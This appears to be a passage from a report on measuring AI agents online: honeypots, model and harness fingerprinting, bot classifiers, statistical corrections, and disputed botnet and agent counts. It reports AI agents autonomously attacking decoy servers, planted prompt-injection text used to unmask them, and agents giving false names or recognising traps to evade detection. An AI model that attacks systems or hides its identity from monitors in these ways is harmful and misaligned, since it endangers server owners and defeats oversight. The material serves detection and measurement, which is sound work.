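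These counts show that AI agents were attacking public servers, but not how common they were. Dividing the three agents by the 16.6 million interactions doesn't give the share of attackers that were agents, because one script can produce thousands of interactions. The servers also mainly attracted attackers who look for easy targets, and could identify only the agents that obeyed the planted text.

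More recent agents might fail both tests. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an agent that, with almost no human help, attacked a decoy run by Amazon's cloud division. The agent picked out the tool that offered passwords in 348 milliseconds, but its 94 actions over the next 12.7 minutes came about eight seconds apart on average. It probably spent some of that time waiting for commands to finish, but a strict limit of 1.7 seconds could have classified it as a person.

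Planted instructions have also become less useful. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried them on five models, asking each agent to report which model it used. None of the 30 attempts produced a correct name. In the 21 runs where the researchers checked the agent's reasoning, the agent always recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 it also called the server a trap. Some agents still sent a reply, so planted text can reveal that a visitor is an AI agent without identifying the model.

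### Traps that identify the model and harness

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made identification part of a task the agent was trying to complete. One of their decoys imitates a server that holds valuable access keys and uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. A visitor must name its model to connect, then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a note on how to undo a change, to receive the keys.

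The researchers first check the visitor's answers for a model name. Agents often name a retired model, so the researchers ignore a list of common false names and accept the first plausible name outside it. If they find none, they compare how often short sequences of letters occur in the agent's writing and in samples from known models.

Across 15 models, this method identified the right one in an average of 90 per cent of runs, whereas guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. On the MCP decoy, the method was right in 88 per cent of runs using only names, 45 per cent using only writing style, and about 91 per cent using both. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point when the researchers tested the method on a harness or type of task left out of the training data.

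Identifying the harness required a different decoy, because the harness has little influence on what the model writes but controls how the model's commands run. The decoy waits 150 seconds before answering one request and records whether and when the visitor gives up. It also records whether several requests arrive together or one after another, and it shows the visitor several fake passwords. Some harnesses hide certain kinds of password from the model, so the password the agent tries is a clue to its harness.

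Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules for interpreting these signs before running the test, and correctly identified the harness in 92 per cent of runs across four harnesses. The result for Claude Code is less certain because they tested it only with Claude Opus 5, which they ran in no other harness, so some of the signs could have come from the model.

Comparing writing styles always returns the closest known model, so it would misidentify a new one. Asking the agent to name its model avoids this problem. In a small deployment on the internet, a decoy recorded DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although neither the model nor the harness was in the original tests.

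Agents can also hide their identity. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while the accuracy of identifying them by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. A count of attacks would still include the disguised agents, but under the names of models that took no part. Other agents may recognise a decoy and leave, in which case the count would miss them.

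### Fingerprints of agents that browse

Website operators have a different problem, because most of their visitors are people and most agents are not attacking anything. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a website can recognise browsing agents by their fingerprints (patterns in their traffic or behaviour).

For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website where visitors could book flights, shop and post in a forum. They gave every visitor a separate web address, so they knew who produced each session. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome, completed 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students completed 546 in total. The researchers trained a classifier on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

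The F1 score measures a classifier's accuracy. It falls when the classifier misses members of a group or puts outsiders in it, and is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details, such as fonts and screen size, and 0.999 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements. For example, people moved the mouse continuously across the page, while agents moved the pointer in a single jump to whatever they were about to click. With both kinds of evidence, the classifier made no mistakes.

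The classifier did worse on a task missing from its training data. Its score based on behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because agents that ran locally used the same few test computers throughout and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise them.

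*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also recorded how each visitor set up its connection and spaced its requests. It compared six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers, with 30 sessions for each agent and crawler. Behaviour alone told the agents and people apart with 100 per cent accuracy. Connection details alone identified people well but could not reliably separate Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. The result for people is weaker than it seems, because all 30 used the researchers' own laptop.

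Neither study tested an agent that was absent from the training data. These classifiers have to choose from the labels they were trained on, which include "human", so a new agent could be counted as a person or as another company's agent. Wang and colleagues state that their classifier isn't designed to identify unseen agents as separate types, though they think the differences between agents and people may carry over to some unseen agents. Kang and colleagues warn that accuracy may decline as agents change, and they did not test later versions.

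### A fingerprint is not an individual

A fingerprint identifies a type of software, and any number of agents can use the same type. If a decoy records 500 attacks by DeepSeek running in Hermes Agent, one of the harnesses in the tests, they could come from one persistent agent or from 500. If the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that METR linked to the Hugging Face attack shared a model and harness, even a perfect classifier would have given them all the same label.

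One agent can also be mistaken for many. In one run, a single agent using Grok 4.6 contacted the MCP decoy 123 times and gave 41 different model names. Across their main tests, Pasquini and colleagues collected 16,925 names from 15 models. Almost half were wrong, and these included 452 different names. Counting each name as a separate agent, or even as a separate model, would not give a usable total.

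Fingerprints can still improve a count that uses other evidence. If two sessions from one address have different fingerprints, at least two programs are probably using that address. They may not be two agents, because a controller can give its subagents different models. Fingerprints can also show which kinds of software are becoming more common, if the method recognises each kind equally well. Pasquini and colleagues identified Grok 4.6 in every run but Tencent's Hy3 in only 79 per cent, so a simple tally would make Hy3 look rarer than it was.

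### When most of the flagged sessions are human

Classification mistakes can make a count too high or too low. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports both errors. At one online marketplace, attackers testing stolen passwords made 414,210 visits while posing as an AI agent. In another case, a real agent looked like an ordinary desktop browser. Counting agents by the names visitors gave would have included the attackers and missed the real agent.

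When agents are rare, even a low false positive rate makes a count of them far too high. Suppose a website has a million sessions, of which 1,000 come from agents, and its classifier detects 90 per cent of agent sessions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 900 agent sessions and 9,990 other sessions, giving a count of 10,890, almost 11 times the true number.

| | Sessions | Flagged as agents |
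|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 900 |
| People and other programs | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 8 per cent of the flagged sessions come from agents, and the count is almost 11 times too high. The classifier labels 99 per cent of all sessions correctly, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they test a large population for a rare disease. They use the Rogan-Gladen correction, which estimates the true share from the share that tested positive:

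true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001, which gives the correct total of 1,000 agent sessions. The formula subtracts the expected false positives and then adds the agents the classifier missed.

It works only if the error rates are accurate. Suppose the website's operator assumes a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but the real rate is slightly different:

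| Real false-positive rate | Sessions flagged | Estimate, assuming 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per cent | 9,891 | −122 |
| 1.0 per cent | 10,890 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 per cent | 11,889 | 2,122 |

If the real false positive rate is 0.9 per cent, the operator subtracts more false positives than there were flagged sessions, and the estimate becomes negative. Rounding it up to zero would hide the problem and suggest that no agents had visited. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. If the classifier detected 80 per cent of the agents instead of the assumed 90, the estimate would be about 890.

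To measure the false-positive rate to within 20 per cent of its true value, the operator would have to test the classifier on about 1.2 million sessions known not to come from agents. The test by Wang and colleagues included only about 109 human sessions. Even with no mistakes in 109 sessions, the real false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues, the limit is 9.5 per cent.

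The rate can also differ between websites. Someone on a phone has no mouse to move, and someone whose browser fills in forms automatically may type nothing. A classifier trained on students at computers could mistake either for an agent. The operator should therefore measure the rate on the website's own visitors, such as those who have recently proved they are human in some other way, though these visitors may not be typical.

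A stricter classifier often gives a better count even though it misses more agents. Suppose the website flags only the clearest cases, which lowers sensitivity to 50 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent. It then flags about 600 sessions, 500 of them from agents. If the real false-positive rate were a tenth lower than assumed, the corrected estimate would be 980 instead of 1,000, whereas the same proportional error in the original example gave an estimate of −122.

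False positives matter much less where agents are common. If 300,000 of the million sessions came from agents and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, 97 per cent of the flagged sessions would be real. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 per cent when it was really 0.9 would change the estimate by less than 0.3 per cent. The method therefore suits a service used mainly by agents better than a typical online shop. In either case, it estimates the number of sessions rather than the number of agents.

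### Counting agents that sign their requests

Agents could remove much of this guesswork by identifying themselves in a way that others can't fake. In Web Bot Auth, an emerging system for doing this, an agent's operator digitally signs part of each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

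Signatures almost eliminate false positives, including impostors like those at the marketplace. But they don't help with agents that never sign, and malicious operators have an obvious reason not to. Wang and colleagues note that the system is voluntary, that agents such as OpenAI's Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern may not take part, and that those taking part can choose which requests to sign.

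Other forms of voluntary identification have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking tools in Cloudflare's free service and sent their seven agents to the protected website. Only Manus failed to complete its tasks, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. A count based on those tools would have found one of the seven agents.

The number of signed agents is therefore a minimum. To estimate the total, an observer would have to divide it by the share of agents that sign. In Arkose Labs' data, 2.3 per cent of legitimate agent sessions carried a verified identity. If that were the share, the true number of sessions would be about 43 times the signed number. The share could also change quickly. If one large company started signing its agents' requests, the signed count might double in a week without any new agents.

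A valid signature also doesn't necessarily identify one agent. If a company signs every request with the same key, a website can confirm that the requests came from that company's agents but can't tell how many agents sent them. If each agent had its own key, the website could count the agents that sign exactly, but the keys would reduce privacy as much as any permanent ID does.

Even if few agents sign their traffic, a website can use the signed sessions to test its classifier. It can hide the signatures from the classifier and check what share of those sessions the classifier still flags. This measures the sensitivity that the Rogan-Gladen formula needs, at least for agents that sign. Agents that avoid signing may also be harder to detect, so the classifier's sensitivity could be lower for them.

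## Build and check an estimate of loosely supervised agents

Counts of addresses, accounts or sessions don't show how closely owners watch their agents, so an observer has to multiply such a count by several assumed factors to estimate how many agents are loosely supervised. The result can easily be uncertain by a factor of ten, and better network measurement would remove only part of that uncertainty.

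### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A harness's update server records 240,000 addresses in one week. Of these, 40,000 belong to rented servers with fixed addresses, and 200,000 belong to home connections whose addresses change every day. A home computer that runs all week uses about eight addresses, so the home addresses represent about 25,000 computers. Adding the 40,000 servers gives about 65,000 hosts.

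The server misses installations that never check for updates, and some hosts run more than one agent. The full calculation is

loosely supervised agents = (hosts recorded / share that check for updates) × agents per host × share loosely supervised

| Step | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts that contacted the server | Churn corrected separately for servers and homes | 65,000 | 65,000 |
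| All hosts | 50 to 80 per cent check for updates | 81,250 | 130,000 |
| All agents | 1 to 1.5 agents per host | 81,250 | 195,000 |
| Loosely supervised agents | 10 to 40 per cent of agents | 8,125 | 78,000 |

The highest estimate is 9.6 times the lowest. The next table shows how much each assumption adds to that range, and how the range would change if the observer had an exact figure for one of them.

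| Assumption | High value divided by low value | Exact figure, if known | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that check for updates | 1.6 | 65 per cent | 10,000 to 60,000 |
| Agents per host | 1.5 | 1.25 | 10,200 to 65,000 |
| Share loosely supervised | 4 | 20 per cent | 16,250 to 39,000 |

Because the three ratios multiply to give 9.6, their logarithms show how much each contributes to the range. The supervision share accounts for log 4 / log 9.6, or 61 per cent, of it. The share that check for updates accounts for 21 per cent, and the number of agents per host for 18 per cent.

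The range of 8,125 to 78,000 assumes that the three errors could all be at their worst in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, a narrower range is reasonable. The usual method is to square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. This gives a range of roughly 12,000 to 54,000, in which the high end is about 4.6 times the low end instead of 9.6 times. But the errors may be related, since owners who turn off update checks may also be the ones who leave their agents alone. In that case the wider range is safer.

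The estimate of 65,000 hosts could also be wrong. If each home address came from a different computer that ran only briefly that week, there would be 240,000 hosts and up to 288,000 loosely supervised agents. The server's daily totals would help show which estimate is closer. If 25,000 home computers ran all week and checked for updates often, the server would record about 50,000 home addresses on a typical day, a quarter of the weekly total. If 200,000 computers each made contact once, it would record about 28,600 a day, a seventh of the total.

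### Evidence about supervision

More traffic data would improve the count of agents but not the estimate of what share are loosely supervised. Even if the observer knew there were exactly 125,000 agents, the estimated number of loosely supervised agents would still range from 12,500 to 50,000.

A model provider has better evidence because it can read the text of each call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Claude judged from the context of each call whether a person was involved, and found signs of one in 73 per cent. When the researchers checked these judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper limit, and at least 27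 per cent of the calls probably had no visible human involvement.

That 27 per cent falls inside the invented range of 10 to 40 per cent, but it is a share of tool calls, not agents. Loosely supervised agents would make 27 per cent of the calls if they were 10 per cent of all agents and each made 3.3 times as many calls as a closely supervised agent. They would also make 27 per cent if they were 40 per cent of all agents and each made 0.55 times as many. Both cases are plausible, since an agent left alone might make many calls to write a large program or only a few to check an inbox. Anthropic could not group API calls into sessions, and it warns that its sample over-represents work that takes many calls, such as programming.

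A call without a person may also come from an agent whose owner checks it often, because the owner may review the finished work in another system, where Anthropic can't observe it. Some of the calls may have come from tests. The study did find the kinds of agent this estimate covers. On a 1 to 10 scale of autonomy, Claude gave an average of 8.0 to routine system checks started by a heartbeat and 7.5 to monitoring email for urgent messages. But Anthropic doesn't report how many agents did this work.

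The same study has fuller data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the company can follow whole sessions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users were still watching, and they interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A typical turn lasted 45 seconds, so the owner was often still at the computer when it ended. Counting every automatically approved session as loosely supervised would therefore give far too high a figure.

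A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70 per cent of decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of decisions about how to do it. The sample includes only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says the excluded non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and that use probably includes many loosely supervised agents.

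Both studies cover one company's customers between late 2025 and April 2026, and programmers make up much of the sample. They provide no data on agents that use other companies' models or run a model locally. Someone estimating the supervision share for a particular harness could use them to rule out an absurd guess, but not to narrow the range of 10 to 40 per cent.

A survey of that harness's owners could narrow it. The survey would need a definition that owners can apply, such as "nobody has looked at what the agent did in the past seven days". If 20 per cent of 400 randomly chosen agents met the definition, the 95 per cent interval would be about 16 to 24 per cent. That would narrow the example's estimate to between 13,000 and 46,800, a bigger improvement than an exact figure for either of the other two assumptions would bring.

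Getting honest answers from a representative sample of owners is harder than reaching 400 of them. Owners who ignore their agents may also ignore a survey. If they respond half as often as other owners, their share would appear to be 20 per cent when it is really one-third. Having the harness record when the owner last opened the agent's log would avoid this problem, although an owner may open a log without reading it.

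### Disputed botnet sizes

To check a published figure, a reader needs to know what the observer counted, over what period, from where and with what corrections. It also helps to know who benefits from a large number. Several well-known botnet figures fail on one or more of these points.

A group of experts told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that most published botnet sizes came from counting IP addresses in a small sample and scaling up, according to *Botnets* (Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder, 2011). The paper advises readers not to put much trust in any figure published without a stated method and time period. Its examples of figures that attracted wide attention include 13 million bots for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab.

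Reports said that Conficker had infected 7 to 9 million machines. The Conficker Working Group, which collected sinkhole data on the worm, warned that the real number of infections was between 25 and 75 per cent of its published count. Plohmann and colleagues calculated from this that Conficker had infected 1 to 3 million machines, so the published count must have been about 4 million. Even the lowest reported figure was more than twice their highest estimate, although the figures may refer to different dates.

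Applying the Working Group's rule to other botnets requires checking the time window. Torpig's true size was about 73 per cent of its daily address count, which is within the rule's range, but only 15 per cent of its ten-day count. Shadowserver dealt with the same problem by publishing three totals, which kept each address in the count for 5, 10 or 30 days after its last activity, so readers could see how much the total depended on that choice. Plohmann and colleagues recommend this approach as an example.

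The choice of unit can affect a count as much as the time window. In 2010, a figure of more than 100 million bots was circulating. Evron (2010), in *Stop Counting Bots*, pointed out that one computer may have 20 or 30 different bots on it. If every infected computer had that many, 100 million bots would be running on only 3 to 5 million computers. Evron called the figure untrue, and also irrelevant because a few thousand extra bots don't make a criminal more dangerous if they already have far more than an attack needs.

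Two estimates of how many computers were infected by Blaster, a worm that spread between Windows computers in 2003, differ by a factor of ten. Threatpost reports that Arbor Networks estimated 800,000 infections, while Microsoft later reported 8 million. Arbor had studied the outbreak with a network telescope, which misses infected computers that are switched off, scan too little or are behind a firewall.

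Microsoft used its Windows Update service to count computers infected with the MSBlast worm. According to HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004), about 8 million computers had used Microsoft's removal tool since January. The service had detected the worm and offered to remove it more than 16 million times, but some of these were repeat visits by people who had put off the repair. Microsoft could not subtract the repeat visits because it recorded only that someone had used the tool, not which computer they used it on.

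Microsoft's 8 million is the better minimum for how many computers needed cleaning, because its tool checked the computers themselves and covered several months. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of infected Windows computers, though a large number did make its removal tool look useful. Arbor's method was better suited to following the outbreak as it happened.

Others had stronger reasons to prefer large numbers. Plohmann and colleagues link the size of published figures to media attention and hopes of funding. Giles Hogben, who edited ENISA's main botnet study, says in Help Net Security's *Tough questions about botnets* that botnet numbers determine hundreds of millions of euros of security spending.

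Figures can also grow as people repeat them. In keynote slides, Helmbrecht (2011), then head of ENISA, described an event where one speaker said Storm had infected hundreds of thousands of machines. A second speaker, citing the first, said millions, and a third, citing the second, said tens of millions. Researchers who tested Storm's members individually found fewer than 40,000 online at a time.

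A publisher's financial interest in a number is a reason to look for the method behind it, but it doesn't prove the number wrong. Doctor Web, which sells antivirus software, published a much higher figure for the Flashback botnet than its competitors did, and its figure turned out to be the best.

### When a rough count can show a trend

A rough count can still show growth or decline accurately if the observer counts the same way every month and the error stays proportionally the same. If an address count is always 3.7 times the number of hosts, a 20 per cent rise in addresses means a 20 per cent rise in hosts, even if the observer doesn't know the ratio.

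The error can change while the method stays the same. Suppose the owners of 10,000 home computers in the invented example move their agents to rented servers. There are still 65,000 hosts, but the count now includes 50,000 fixed addresses and 120,000 home addresses. The total falls from 240,000 to 170,000, which looks like a 29 per cent drop in use. Publishing separate totals for homes and servers would reveal the move.

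The total number of agents may also follow a different trend from the number of loosely supervised ones. If a harness has 100,000 agents all year while the loosely supervised share rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the number of loosely supervised agents doubles but the traffic count stays flat. Such a shift is plausible because Anthropic found that people approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, though an influx of new users could hide it.

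When the method has to change, for example because a harness starts using a different update server, the observer should run the old and new methods together for at least a month and publish both results. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the next change in the estimate comes from the new method and how much from a change in the number of agents.

### Half a million exposed copies of OpenClaw

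*ASTELD* cites a figure of more than 500,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw, which comes from one search during an interview. The paper's reference list leads to an article by the news site VentureBeat. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran the search while speaking to VentureBeat at RSAC, a security conference. He used Censys, a service that scans the internet and lets customers query the results. Maor said that there had been about 6,300 copies in the first week and 230,000 a week before the interview, and that there were now "almost half a million". nextcoreenews (2026) dates the search to 24 March.

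*ASTELD* turned this into "500,000+" copies reachable from the internet. In the same sentence, it gives the same figure for running copies, though that number should be larger because it includes copies that outsiders can't reach. A reader could easily take the two figures as separate measurements that confirm each other.

Other counts from the same two months make the half million hard to accept:

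| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | More than 21,000 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 |
| About 17 March | Maor, using Censys | 230,000 |
| 24 March | Maor, using Censys | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 |

The first figure is from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and the second is from Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Constantinescu (2026) reported the third in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* and noted that it was far above other counts published the same day.

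The last figure is the most informative because CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) includes the search that produced it. The search matched hosts that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw on its usual port and had scanned since 30 March. Maor had found about eight times as many copies in the same service a week earlier. Owners are unlikely to have closed or deleted seven-eighths of those copies within a week. Maor's search may have included old records, other ports or pages that only mentioned OpenClaw, but the accounts of the interview don't give the search terms.

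CyberDesserts compares its result with SecurityScorecard's and concludes that exposure fell by 53 per cent in six weeks. This is weak evidence of a trend because the counts came from two companies using different scanners. In Maor's figures, exposure appears to have more than doubled in one of those weeks. Determining whether exposure was rising or falling would require running one published search repeatedly.

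Even a reliable fall in the count would not show that people had stopped using OpenClaw. CyberDesserts points out that an agent disappears from the count when its owner closes the port, even if the agent keeps running. The count also overrepresents agents on rented servers, because a home router usually hides the computers behind it. About half of the 63,070 copies were on the networks of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

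A reasonable minimum for the number of OpenClaw installations at the end of March is 63,070. To estimate the total, an observer would have to divide that figure by the share of installations that are exposed. If the share were 50 per cent, the total would be about 126,000, and if it were 5 per cent, about 1.26 million. None of these sources measured the share, or how closely owners supervised their agents. Cato Networks and SecurityScorecard both sell security services, so a large number of exposed installations helps their business, but the missing search terms are a better reason to doubt the half million.

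### A forecast of trillions of agents

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that the number of AI agents will grow from between 50 and 100 billion in 2026 to between 2 and 5 trillion in 2036. The lower figure for 2026 is about six agents for every person on Earth. It is so large partly because the paper counts chatbots, AI software embedded in devices, and microservices (small programs that each do one job within a larger application) as agents. Many of these have no harness and take no actions of their own.

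The forecast doesn't start from a count of agents. Its main model multiplies the number of internet-connected devices by an assumed number of agents per device:

agents = (25 billion × 1.05^t) × (2 × 50^(t/10))

Here t is the number of years after 2026. The first part gives about 41 billion devices in 2036, and the second gives 100 agents per device, for a total of 4.1 trillion agents. Devices increase by only 63 per cent, so nearly all the growth comes from the assumption that agents per device will rise from 2 to 100. If agents per device stayed at 2, the forecast for 2036 would be 81 billion. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues explain the rise by general trends in software, not by measurements of devices.

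They report that changing the growth rates by 1 per cent can change the results by up to 30 per cent, and treat this as a sign that the model is robust. But the test barely varies the main assumption, which is that the forecast ends with 100 agents per device. Ending with 10 instead would cut the forecast by 90 per cent.

Two other models in the paper include a limit on growth, but both take the limit of 5 trillion as given, so they aren't independent evidence for it. One of them uses a Gompertz curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. As printed, its formula gives practically no agents in 2026 instead of 50 billion. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reuses the formula should correct it first.

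The traffic figures contain a larger inconsistency. The paper assumes that each agent uses 2 gigabytes of data a day, so 50 billion agents, the forecast's starting point, would use 100 exabytes (100 billion gigabytes) a day. But its review of earlier research puts worldwide traffic in 2026 at only 0.5 to 1 exabyte a day. Even if agents produced all of that traffic, there could be at most 500 million of them, a hundredth of the starting point. At least one of these figures must be wrong, possibly the one for worldwide traffic.

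Refai-Ahmed works for the chip maker AMD, and Tatipamula works for the network equipment maker Ericsson. Both companies would benefit if customers prepared for trillions of agents. The forecast may still be useful for exploring how networks would handle very heavy automated traffic, but it is not evidence of how many AI agents exist or will exist.

### What to publish with an estimate

Anyone who publishes an estimate of loosely supervised agents should state:

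- what counts as one agent, how the count treats subagents, and how rarely an owner must check an agent for it to be loosely supervised;
- the dates of the observation window, and whether the figure is a footprint or a live population;
- where the observer counted, the exact search or rule used, and which agents could not appear;
- the uncorrected count, and the size and source of every correction;
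- where the supervision share comes from and whose agents it describes;
- the full range, and which assumption contributes most to it;
- any change in method since the previous estimate;
- who paid for the work and what they sell.
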